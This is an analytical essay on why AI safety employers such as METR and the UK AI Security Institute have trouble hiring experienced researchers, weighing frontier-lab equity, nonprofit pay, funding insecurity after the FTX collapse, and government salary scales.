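Anthropic's accounts imply a lower figure for equity but also indicate a pay gap. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that stock-based pay made up an estimated $1.1 billion of the company's personnel costs in a recent quarter. Annualized and spread over about 5,300 employees, that is roughly $830,000 each, which would bring the lab's four-year pay total to about $5.1 million.

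This probably understates what Anthropic's staff receive. The company grants much of its equity as restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that employees get once certain conditions are met. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that Anthropic had not counted any of these units as an expense at the end of June 2026, because one condition was that the company go public. It still had $23.7 billion of this expense to record, or about $4.5 million per employee.

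Much larger figures appeared when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* calculated that options and stock units came to nearly $44 million per employee at $83 a share, but warned that this was only an average. The average is a bad guide to what a new recruit would get. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of the current staff joined later, and early employees, who joined when the shares were cheap, presumably hold much of the total. The $44 million also comes largely from a rise in the share price that nobody could have counted on when they took the job.

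### The cost of leaving a lab

Somebody who already works at a frontier lab has a further reason to stay. Employers normally hand over equity in stages, a process called vesting, and an employee who leaves generally loses whatever has not yet vested. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives an example, though it concerns an executive. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, received options in 2024 to buy 14 million shares at $1.30 each. A quarter of them vested after one year, and the rest were to vest monthly over the following three. At the end of 2025, about 8.2 million had not vested. With the shares at $17.66, those options were worth roughly $134 million after subtracting the purchase price.

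The same schedule can be applied to the researcher in the example. Suppose the lab grants her $6 million of equity when she joins, and METR approaches her 18 months later. By then, a quarter has vested at the one-year mark and another eighth over the next six months, so she owns $2.25 million and would give up $3.75 million by leaving. It would take seven and a half years at METR's top salary to earn that much. If the share price has doubled since she joined, she would give up $7.5 million. (This is not an extra loss on top of the equity in the table. It is the same money, as it looks to somebody who has already taken the lab job.)

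A rising share price therefore makes it more expensive for employees to leave, even if they are offered nothing new. Anthropic's shares went from $17.66 at the end of 2025 to $83 when the company listed eleven months later, so a grant worth $1 million at the start of that period was worth $4.7 million at the end. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that outstanding options were worth about $98 billion at the end of June 2026 and that $50 billion of this had vested, so employees would together have given up nearly half if they had all left that day.

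Employees who leave keep their vested shares, so they lose less as more shares vest. OpenAI has also dropped its six-month wait before new employees' equity begins to vest, so someone who leaves very early can now keep some equity.

Vested equity can even make leaving easier once people can sell it. In 2025, Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell back up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. It ran a much larger sale, worth about $4.66 billion, in April 2026. Somebody with $2 million in savings can live very comfortably on a METR salary and may care less about earning another $2 million.

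The November listing should therefore help test the pay explanation. Many current and former Anthropic employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, and can sell a further 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. If money was the main thing keeping them at the lab, some should start applying to places like METR once they can sell. If hardly any do, there must be another reason they stay. Plausible reasons include their colleagues, their access to the newest models and their sense that the lab is where safety work matters most.

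Recruits who hold lab shares pose a particular problem for an evaluator, because it has to judge those labs. Barnes has written that she sold all her OpenAI equity to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest with METR's work. A recruit who felt obliged to do the same would lose her unvested shares and any later rise in the price of the vested ones she sold.

### The bidding for top researchers

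The largest offers came in 2025, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried to hire senior people away from rival companies by offering them hundreds of millions of dollars, and in a few cases as much as $1 billion. More than 20 OpenAI employees left for Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that OpenAI responded in August with one-time bonuses, some worth millions. The company told investors that it expected its stock-based pay to rise by about $3 billion a year until 2030.

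Anthropic's personnel costs reached $1.711 billion in one quarter of 2026, about three and a half times as much as a year earlier, though much of the increase came from hiring more people.

No safety nonprofit could match the biggest of these packages. A single offer of $1 billion is about 14 times what METR raised in six months. But very few people received such offers, and a safety organization doesn't need those particular people. The bidding matters more because it also led OpenAI to pay other researchers and engineers bonuses for staying. They were much closer to the people METR is looking for, and each bonus increased the pay cut they would take by leaving.

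### Nonprofits that pay less than METR

Unlike the small employers in BlueDot's interviews, METR says it can compete with the top labs, at least on base salary.

At $200,000 a year, the smaller nonprofit in the example pays about a tenth of what the lab pays over four years. An extra $50,000 a year would add only $200,000 to the four-year total, which barely changes that comparison but matters much more to the person taking the job. Someone who moves from a lab to METR keeps her monthly income but gives up future wealth. If she moves to the smaller nonprofit, her monthly income falls by more than half, so she may have to move house or change her children's school. She also has to hope that donations continue, since few nonprofits are as well funded as METR. Government institutes often pay even less but usually offer more job security.

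If METR can't fill its vacancies despite being one of the best-paying nonprofits in the field, the others could presumably raise salaries a lot and still have vacancies. METR's salaries may also draw people mostly from other safety organizations. A researcher earning $200,000 at one of those would gain about $1.2 million over four years by moving to METR. The move would fill a post at METR without adding an experienced person to the field.

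### How much of METR's shortage pay explains

METR offers half a million dollars a year and still lacks people, which could mean that pay is not the main obstacle. It could also mean that pay remains a very large obstacle, because that salary without equity is still a cut of several million dollars over four years.

The pay gap depends on where potential applicants work now. A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic would take a very large pay cut to join METR, but even the bottom of METR's range would be a raise for most university professors and for engineers at many ordinary software companies. Engineers at other large technology companies are somewhere in between, since they often receive shares too, but usually in companies whose value rises more slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic together have fewer than 10,000 employees, many of whom don't do machine learning, while the profession has tens of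 thousands of experienced researchers and many more senior engineers. Most potential applicants therefore work at neither lab, so lost lab equity can't be what keeps them from applying.

However, METR may be recruiting mainly from the group for whom the pay gap is largest. Its March advert was for people who knew how frontier machine-learning research succeeds and fails in practice, and who had led large projects from idea to delivery. Few people gain this experience outside the leading companies. METR was also hiring mainly for a team that builds and runs its tests on new models, and it described this work as much closer to software engineering than to research science. A professor for whom the salary would have been a raise could still have seen nothing in the advert that resembled her research. She would then have dropped out at step three, before considering pay.

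Other terms in the advert would put off some well-paid engineers. METR wanted its technical staff in the Berkeley office three to five days a week. Its hiring process can include take-home tests and an in-person work trial of about two days. METR pays candidates for both, but somebody with a demanding job and a family still has to find the time.

According to 金融界, METR's president, Chris Painter, thought more employees of AI companies might join METR if the industry had clear rules, even though METR offers similar salaries without equity. He presumably meant that outside evaluation would then look like an established profession with a secure future. One bill under discussion in Washington would create that kind of work by requiring large developers to accept third-party safety audits.

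Pay probably explains a large part of why METR can't hire from frontier labs, but little of why it doesn't attract more experienced people from elsewhere. It would explain more at nonprofits that pay much less than METR. METR could check this by asking everyone who withdraws an application or declines an offer why they did so and where they worked, and publishing the totals.

METR could also try to match industry pay. Matching the example's $7.8 million over four years would mean paying one senior researcher about $1.9 million a year in cash. The $71 million it has raised could cover that for a handful of people, and METR has said that it would go well above its range for exceptional candidates. But if it paid five newcomers four times as much as their colleagues, it would have to explain the difference to those colleagues. Paying all 35 that much for even one year would take nearly everything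 it has raised.

### Lower pay as a test of commitment

Safety organizations may also have reason not to match the labs' pay. They want to hire people who care about the risk, which is hard to check in an interview because any candidate can say the right things. Willingness to give up money is harder to fake, so the people who still apply to an organization that pays less than its rivals are more likely to want the job for its purpose. They may also need less supervision and be less likely to leave for a better offer. Lower pay has a further advantage for an evaluator, because someone who has turned down a lab's money may find it easier to publish bad news about that lab.

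The pay cut a candidate accepts is an imperfect measure of how much she cares about safety, because it also depends on her previous job and her wealth. An engineer who leaves a frontier lab for METR may give up $4 million, while a professor who joins on the same salary gives up nothing. An early Anthropic employee with $20 million in vested shares can afford to turn down another million, but a colleague who joined last year and has a mortgage may be unable to, even if she cares just as much.

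Low pay is likely to exclude more experienced people than recent graduates, because experienced people are more likely to have children, debts and a partner whose career ties them to a place. A 24-year-old can live on a modest salary for a few years to find out whether the work suits her. An organization that relied on low pay to find committed staff could end up with many enthusiastic juniors and few people able to supervise them, which is roughly what people in the field describe.

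Employers can also test motivation more directly. A paid work trial lets them see how a candidate handles a dull but important task, and a long conversation about AI risk shows whether they have thought about it before. Anyone who could work at a lab already gives up money to take even the best-paid job at METR, so METR would gain little by paying less.

A committed lab researcher could also argue that she would do more good by keeping her job and donating the difference. The $5.8 million pre-tax pay gap between the lab and METR would cover more than 11 years of a researcher's time at METR's top salary. This doesn't work for METR itself, which runs on donations but does not accept money from frontier AI companies or their employees, and Barnes says it isn't short of money. Other safety nonprofits might use her donation well, but they would still have to find somebody with her experience to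 hire.

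## The FTX collapse and job security at safety nonprofits

METR has raised enough money that a new recruit there needn't worry much about next year's salary. Most safety nonprofits can't promise that, because they depend on grants. Someone considering an offer from one of them has to ask how long its funding will last as well as what it pays, and an engineer with a steady job may decide not to take the risk.

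People who make this argument often cite the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which eliminated a large new funder of AI safety within days.

### Nine months of the Future Fund

In February 2022, FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried and several colleagues began financing the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), its four-person team planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion. Safe development of AI was among the fund's main interests. The fund also wanted professionals and academics to step away from their current work to work on such problems, and it told one questioner that they could apply directly. For a few weeks, an engineer with no employer in the field could ask the fund to pay for a change of career.

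The fund made grants quickly. A three-week open call drew about 1,700 applications, and it supported 69 of them. It also gave more than 100 people grantmaking budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually reviewed their choices within 72 hours. By June, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth about $20 million. By September, it had committed about $160 million, but it was paying some of the grants in instalments.

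On 11 November, FTX filed for bankruptcy. The fund's team resigned the same day and wrote that it would probably be unable to honour its commitments. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes the case of Korbinian Kettnaker, who had just begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge. The fund had promised him $158,000 for fees and living costs and had paid none of it. His college gave him until the end of January to find other money, but he couldn't and left on 1 February.

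Grantees who had lost FTX funding would naturally have turned to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly gives away the money of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. But Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk and two related areas. It expected many more requests after FTX's collapse, and its own capital had shrunk over the year, partly because Meta's share price had fallen. It continued to honour existing grants and hoped to end the pause within about a month, but it planned to be more selective afterwards. Even a nonprofit that had never received FTX money could therefore have struggled to make a job offer that winter.

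Open Philanthropy also put out an emergency call for applications from people who had lost FTX grants. It judged the applications by its ordinary standard, which was about to rise, and warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction. Applicants without an urgent deadline could wait six weeks or more for an answer.

### Demands for repayment

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can order people to return payments that a company made in the 90 days before it filed, a process called clawback. In December, FTX (2022), by then under new management, invited recipients of its donations to send the money back and threatened to sue those who didn't for the money plus interest. A grantee who had passed the money on to another charity could still owe it. In February, FTX sent confidential letters setting a deadline at the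 end of the month.

A member of Open Philanthropy's legal team advised grantees to get a written release from further claims before returning any money, because otherwise they might have to pay twice. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of grants ranging from $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him.

*Habryka's Quick takes* cites court records showing that the American arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that then housed several effective altruism projects, moved to return all $22.5 million it had received from FTX in 2022. BERI, which supports university research on existential risk, returned all its FTX money in a settlement. In October 2023, FTX asked a court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, over at least $6.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation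 Information* (2023).

FTX eventually recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits of all kinds without going to court, according to a court-appointed examiner whose findings Molly summarized for other grantees in *FTX Examiner Report*. Molly, who followed the case for Open Philanthropy, also knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demands. Grantees could still face new claims until November 2024, when the deadline passed, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*.

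Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, had spent or committed its FTX money before the bankruptcy. It says it had run out of money by early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter.

The collapse makes safety work look precarious, but it hit people with individual grants harder than people with jobs. Kettnaker lost his entire income, and grantees with money in the bank were personally liable for it. Employees were better protected because demands for repayment normally went to their employers. The technical field roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so the collapse can't have done lasting damage to the number of jobs. It may still have damaged the field's reputation as a place to work, but nobody is known to have asked experienced practitioners whether it put them off.

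### Who pays for the field now

The collapse left the field more dependent on Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient had put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. (Transformer, a publication about AI, gets most of its funding from Coefficient.) The $205 million figure is now much too low, because Coefficient often adds grants to its public list long after making them. Later counts show $324 million from the relevant fund in 2025 alone.

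The best overview of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant platform Manifund last updated on 1 November. Many of its numbers are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
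| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Others listed | $17 million | $53 million |

By these figures, Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the money in 2025 and 54% in 2026. Both shares are rough because some donations between funders are counted twice, and because Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. Its public list showed only about $287 million for 2026 by the autumn, though it had announced at least another $240 million elsewhere. About 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

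Counting funders also overstates the number of donors, because Moskovitz gives through several of them. He is supplying $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which long distributed the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Applicants who turn to that fund after Coefficient rejects them may therefore still depend on Moskovitz. He is also one of the donors behind Lightcone Commons, a new scheme whose donors share a panel of evaluators. If he lost his fortune or his interest in AI, three of the funders in the table would have less to give at the same time.

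### How long a grant lasts

Grants to established groups can run for several years. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years and Redwood Research more than $70 million over two. New projects get shorter grants. BlueDot's own seed grants last six to 12 months, and a joint programme of Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind offered one to two years of funding.

There is no reliable public figure for the typical runway of a safety nonprofit. A group with a one-year grant and no savings has, on average over the year, six months of funding left. It must also apply for more well before the money runs out, since decisions can be slow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September. A group relying on that money would have needed at least five months' salaries in the bank when it applied.

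The fund also withdrew a recommended grant to one researcher three days after publishing its list, over public statements it found objectionable. Funders can also cut back or close. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly gave small grants to individuals and new projects, made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 and about 20 in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and a new fund replaced it.

An organization that loses its main funder may have nowhere else to apply. The five funders expected to be the largest in 2026 account for almost 90% of the money in the table. None of them runs a general application process, although Coefficient invites proposals for certain kinds of work. Open competitions draw many applicants and award little money. One, grantmaking.ai, divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applicants in 2026, an average of about $30,000, which wouldn't pay one engineer at METR for three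 months. Other donors may see a refusal from Coefficient as a bad sign, since it has by far the largest staff for judging such work.

An organization can survive a funder's refusal. When Open Philanthropy stopped funding everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong, Lightcone kept the forum and largely gave up a grantmaking programme it had hoped would bring in new donors. Arkose, Gates's outreach organization, closed for lack of funds.

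### The expected length of a job

Suppose a nonprofit has money for one year, and each year its funder renews the grant with probability *p*. A new employee is sure of the first year, and if the grant is renewed, she is in the same position as on her first day. The expected length of her job in years, *E*, is therefore 1 + *pE*, which gives *E* = 1/(1 − *p*).

| Chance of renewal each year | Expected length of job | Chance that it lasts four years |
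|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 years | 86% |
| 90% | 10 years | 73% |
| 80% | 5 years | 51% |
| 70% | 3.3 years | 34% |

Small differences in the chance of renewal matter a lot. At 90%, an applicant would probably lose interest in the job before its funding ended, but at 70% she should expect to be looking for work again in little more than three years. Funders don't publish renewal rates, so she has to guess, and an outsider who remembers FTX may guess too low.

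Longer grants improve job security more than they might seem to. If a funder has an 80% chance of renewing each grant, switching from one-year to three-year grants raises the expected length of the job from five years to 15, and the chance that it lasts four years from 51% to 80%.

A second funder would help too, if it decided independently of the first. If either funder could keep the nonprofit open, and each agreed to do so in 80% of years, independent decisions would mean that both refused in only 4% of years and the job lasted 25 years on average. If the two always decided alike, the job would still last only five years on average. November 2022 was close to the second case, because one big funder disappeared and the other stopped making most new commitments.

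In the model, every refusal ends the job, but a nonprofit may cut some jobs and keep others, and many employees leave earlier for their own reasons.

### Mortgages, children and visas

Losing a job is far harder for some people than for others. With $60,000 in savings, a new graduate who spends $3,000 a month can go 20 months without a salary, while an engineer who spends $12,000 a month on a mortgage and two children can go five. Many experienced people have saved more than $60,000, though.

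Visa rules shorten the time further. A foreign engineer in the United States on an H-1B, the usual work visa for specialists, has generally had up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave, regardless of savings.

There is little direct evidence that these worries keep experienced people out of safety nonprofits. The founder of a new safety organization, who was hiring in 2023, thought that almost nobody with a family or previous work experience would risk living on grants as an independent researcher, but that many people at technology companies, typically with a solid machine-learning background, would leave for a salaried job at a safety organization. This is the impression of one person who was arguing for more such organizations. If it is right, insecurity deters experienced people from grants much more than from jobs.

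The interviews with conference authors don't settle the matter either. Job security wasn't among the main reasons people gave Gates for not working on alignment, but Gates asked about research topics rather than jobs, and did so in early 2022, when the Future Fund was just opening.

### Finding another job

Most experienced machine-learning engineers who lost a job would soon find another, because they are in demand. If the smaller nonprofit from the pay comparison, which pays $200,000, had a 20% chance of closing each year, and an engineer there would need six months to find new work, closure would cost her $100,000, an expected loss of about $20,000 a year. The frontier lab in the same comparison paid about $1.75 million a year more. An engineer who accepted that pay cut is unlikely to have been deterred by another $20,000.

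The reply works less well for a professor. She can go back to industry but probably not to the tenured post she gave up, and universities hire senior people slowly. Unless her university grants her leave, the move is nearly irreversible. Job security may therefore matter most to academics, many of whom would get a raise by moving.

The other difficulty is that donors whose wealth is in technology shares tend to become poorer just when technology companies stop hiring. The 2022 funding shock came during a slump in technology, and Meta announced about 11,000 job cuts two days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Even so, a slump would have to be very long for job insecurity to cost someone as much as giving up lab equity.

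METR's vacancies also count against insecurity as the main explanation, since its funding is secure.

The remedy is fairly cheap for smaller employers. A nonprofit could set aside six months' pay for each recruit and promise it to her if funding ended. For the engineer in the example, this would tie up $100,000, about as much as paying her an extra $25,000 a year for four years, but the nonprofit would keep the money if she left for another reason. Stating in the job advert how long current funding will last would cost nothing, although an employer with only eight months left might be reluctant to do so.

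### New money in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, most of the large funders expected to give far more than they had the year before. In September, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new safety organizations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years through a new fund that considers individuals at any career stage.

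Some of the money is for people changing careers. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and decides in about 12 days on average. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organizations, offers up to $500,000 for a transition and says it has supported 200 people. Halcyon's maximum would cover a year at the top of METR's salary range, but the grantee would then need an employer or another grant.

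The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is nominally the largest new source of funding. In June it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI. By November, it had not published a list of recipients, and safety organizations had no way to apply. An evaluator such as METR, which turns down money from frontier AI companies, would also have to decide whether the Foundation was separate enough from OpenAI to accept its money.

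Employees of AI companies could also give a lot, now that many of them can sell their shares. The funders' totals don't show how much these employees already give, and some organizations refuse their donations. Astralis, for example, accepts no money from major AI companies or their staff.

A for-profit safety company can raise money from investors and customers as well as donors, and it can offer equity. Coefficient has started to invest in companies working on AI safety and biosecurity, and it expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. By default, it donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to avoid a financial interest in companies its policy work might affect. But start-ups are not very secure employers, and they have to build something customers will pay for, which may not be the research their staff joined to do.

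Much of this new wealth depends on the value of AI companies. If their shares fell sharply, the OpenAI Foundation and the employees would have less to give, investors would probably back fewer safety start-ups, and the frontier labs might stop hiring at the same time. An engineer who took a safety job in 2026 because the field had become rich would face much the same risk as one who had stayed at a lab.

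## The UK AI Security Institute and recruitment on government pay

Government employers can offer steadier funding than most safety nonprofits, but they usually pay less. The AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, pays everyone below its senior leaders less than the bottom of METR's salary range. It has still built a technical team of more than 100 people since 2023, nearly three times METR's entire staff.

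The institute is also unusual in the field because politicians and civil servants set it up, whereas many safety nonprofits grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose how to do the most good. Comparing the institute with those nonprofits is therefore useful for assessing several explanations of the shortage, though they differ in so many ways that the comparison is hard to interpret.

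### From one researcher to more than 100

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair in June 2023, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join. Hogarth's team took the name Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In November, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that it would become the AI Safety Institute. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

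In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named two established academics. Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme before an international summit that November. Other recruits had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft, or at safety organizations such as Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

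Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, joined in October 2023 and later became chief technology officer. By May 2024, there were more than 30 technical researchers, and Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield were research directors alongside Gal, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Irving and Summerfield had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, according to the institute's *About* page, which lists Irving as chief scientist.

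The technical team had reached about 100 by August 2025, having added about 70 people in 15 months. The AI Security Institute's June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*, put total staff at about 200, with over 100 in technical roles. In October 2026, the institute still gave the number of technical staff as "over 100". The team may therefore have grown little since August 2025, although "over 100" could cover a fair amount of growth.

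The institute doesn't publish how many of these people are experienced practitioners. In September 2026, its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, was advertising jobs at levels from junior to principal scientist. One of its two leaders, Xander Davies, is 25 and joined after studying at Harvard.

Some of the early recruits had already worked at safety organizations, and Krueger's group at Cambridge studied alignment. When such people join the institute, the field gains no experienced researchers. Recruits from Microsoft and Oxford are more likely to have been new to the field. The institute has shown that a government can hire people who already take AI risk seriously, but there is less evidence that a government can attract people who had never considered safety work.

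### The claim of 50 years' experience

Hogarth reported in September 2023 that his researchers had "over 50 years of collective experience at the frontier of AI". Eleven weeks earlier the total had been three years, all of it Rajkumar's. Hogarth also invited researchers to apply in the same report, and the claim probably helped recruitment, because an experienced researcher might hesitate to join a department where nobody else understood her work.

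However, the total shows little about how senior the recruits were. Fifty years could come from five people with ten years each or 25 people with two. Hogarth didn't give the number of researchers, define the frontier of AI, or specify whether someone like Gal, who kept his university post, counted in full. He still used the total as a measure of progress, and the Frontier AI Taskforce raised it to 150 years in its second report.

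Later headcounts suggest that Hogarth's figure of 150 years of combined experience was generous. The AI Security Institute's *Third progress report* counted 23 new researchers since October 2023, and the team had just over 30 in May 2024. If few people had left, there were probably ten to 15 researchers when Hogarth gave the figure, with an average of ten to 15 years of experience each. Modern large language models were only about five years old at the time, so the total must have included earlier machine-learning research, advisers, or people who left before May. By May 2024, Hogarth was reporting the number of researchers but no longer their combined experience.

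### Pay and the technical allowance

The institute splits each salary into civil-service base pay and a technical allowance. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, from September 2026, gives the full scale:

| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
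| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

At level 7, the allowance nearly doubles the base salary. These jobs are outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists, on the grounds that they require deep expertise in frontier AI.

The allowance doesn't count towards the pension. The institute contributes 28.97% of base pay, about £21,600 a year at level 7. The same rate on the whole salary would be about £42,000. A candidate who compares the institute with another public employer on salary alone could therefore overestimate the gain from joining.

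The institute's pay ceiling has not risen recently. Senior technical staff generally earned £105,000 to £145,000 in August 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025) advert, though the institute offered to consider more for that post. Tech Nation's undated *Cyber Security researcher* advert lists the same total pay at every level, but with lower base pay and larger allowances. If that advert is older, as seems likely, the institute has since moved money from allowances into base pay. This would give staff a better pension but no more take-home pay, at a time when the value of lab equity was rising fast.

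The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes recruitment as a challenge and converts the £145,000 ceiling to about $195,000. That is close to the $200,000 assumed earlier for a small nonprofit, so a researcher who chose the institute over a frontier lab would again earn about a tenth as much over four years. The article also reports that many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, but gives no number.

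Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was close to a $900 billion valuation. Hogarth called the decision "expensive" and mentioned that he had a mortgage.

The politics of public pay, rather than the institute's budget, probably keeps salaries down. The institute receives £66 million a year, and employing 100 people at level 7 would cost about £16.7 million including pensions, a quarter of its budget. But ministers might find it hard to defend paying researchers several times as much as the officials who run the institute. In June 2026 it advertised for a director at £100,000 to £162,500, so a new director on the minimum would have a lower salary than a level 5 researcher.

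The same salaries would be more attractive to British academics, since £145,000 is more than most professors in the country earn. For them, the main drawback of moving is often giving up a permanent post.

### Joining without resigning

The institute has reduced that cost for some people by letting them keep their old jobs. Gal, for example, remained an associate professor at Oxford while he was research director.

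Secondments work in a similar way. An employer lends a member of staff, who can return after a fixed period. In 2023, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the founders of the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, agreed to join on secondment to develop tests of AI's social effects. A 2024 agreement with Canada was meant to let the two countries' institutes exchange staff. Job adverts still mention secondments, but the institute doesn't publish how many people have joined this way.

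The jobs can also be short. The institute asked for a commitment of at least 12 months in its research director advert, and some people describe working there as a "tour of duty" in government. A professor might be able to get a year's leave for this, but a lab employee would find it harder because she would normally lose her unvested equity, even if she wanted to come back soon.

Researchers can also work on the institute's problems without joining it. Its Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The institute says outside partners supplied part of the money. Such grants suit the conference authors who told Gates they wanted a concrete problem close to their own research. But the grants don't fill the institute's vacancies, and they may make a professor less likely to apply for a job there, since she can do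 the research from her own laboratory.

In May 2024, the institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there. In October 2026, all eight openings on its job board were in London. Four were open invitations to express interest, including one for research directors. These suggest that the institute is willing to create a post for a strong candidate, though they could also mean that it has trouble filling such posts.

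### Access, official standing and secure funding

Recruits to the institute can test unreleased models from several companies, with ample computing power. Few people outside the labs have such access, and an employee of one lab wouldn't normally be able to study its rivals' unreleased models. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test it. Researchers can also take their findings directly to ministers and national security officials, which few nonprofits could promise.

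The job has limits that might put off an established scientist. The institute has no regulatory powers, and companies don't tell its researchers how they train their best models. It also keeps much of its research private, which matters to academics because their reputations depend on what they publish. However, the institute does promise opportunities to publish in its advert for red team jobs.

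Access to the models also depends on voluntary agreements. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The institute wrote that month that no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In the weeks between, a researcher who had taken a large pay cut to work on the newest models would have had reason to worry about losing access to them.

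The institute's funding looks more secure. It received £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, nearly two years' spending at the current rate. The institute has also survived two changes of prime minister. Its American equivalent also has government backing but gets about $10 million a year.

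### Departures and retention

The institute is not known to publish how many people leave or where they go, so outsiders can't tell how many it has lost to frontier labs. In the most prominent change of 2026, Leung stepped back from her full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford rather than joining a lab.

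The institute's management changed too. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in June. By the end of November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were directors, as their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) shows.

Officials have said little in public about retention. The June advert asked the new director to build a culture that "attracts and retains exceptional talent" and to stay for at least three years, though the contract wouldn't require them to stay that long. Employers routinely use such wording, so it isn't evidence that staff were leaving.

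Short stays would still create a lot of recruitment work. If 100 technical staff stayed for two years on average, the institute would have to hire 50 people a year to stay the same size. If they stayed for four years, it would have to hire 25. Either this turnover or a decision to stop growing could explain why the reported size of the team has barely changed since August 2025.

### Why the comparison can't isolate one cause

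METR pays about twice as much as the institute and has a much smaller team, which suggests that high pay is neither necessary nor sufficient to build a large technical team. The institute's official standing or its access to models may explain its success, but so may differences in location, budget and the range of work the two employers offer. The institute hires many junior people and covers subjects from chemical weapons to political persuasion, while METR may be more selective.

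Location alone could matter a great deal. An engineer with a family in London would probably compare the institute with other London employers rather than with those in California, where many of the highest-paying AI jobs are.

The evidence on culture is just as hard to interpret. A researcher who felt out of place in the effective altruism movement might prefer a government department. But the institute hired several of its first researchers from established safety organizations, so some of them may have been comfortable there. It would help to know how many recruits had previously ruled out working for a safety nonprofit, and why.

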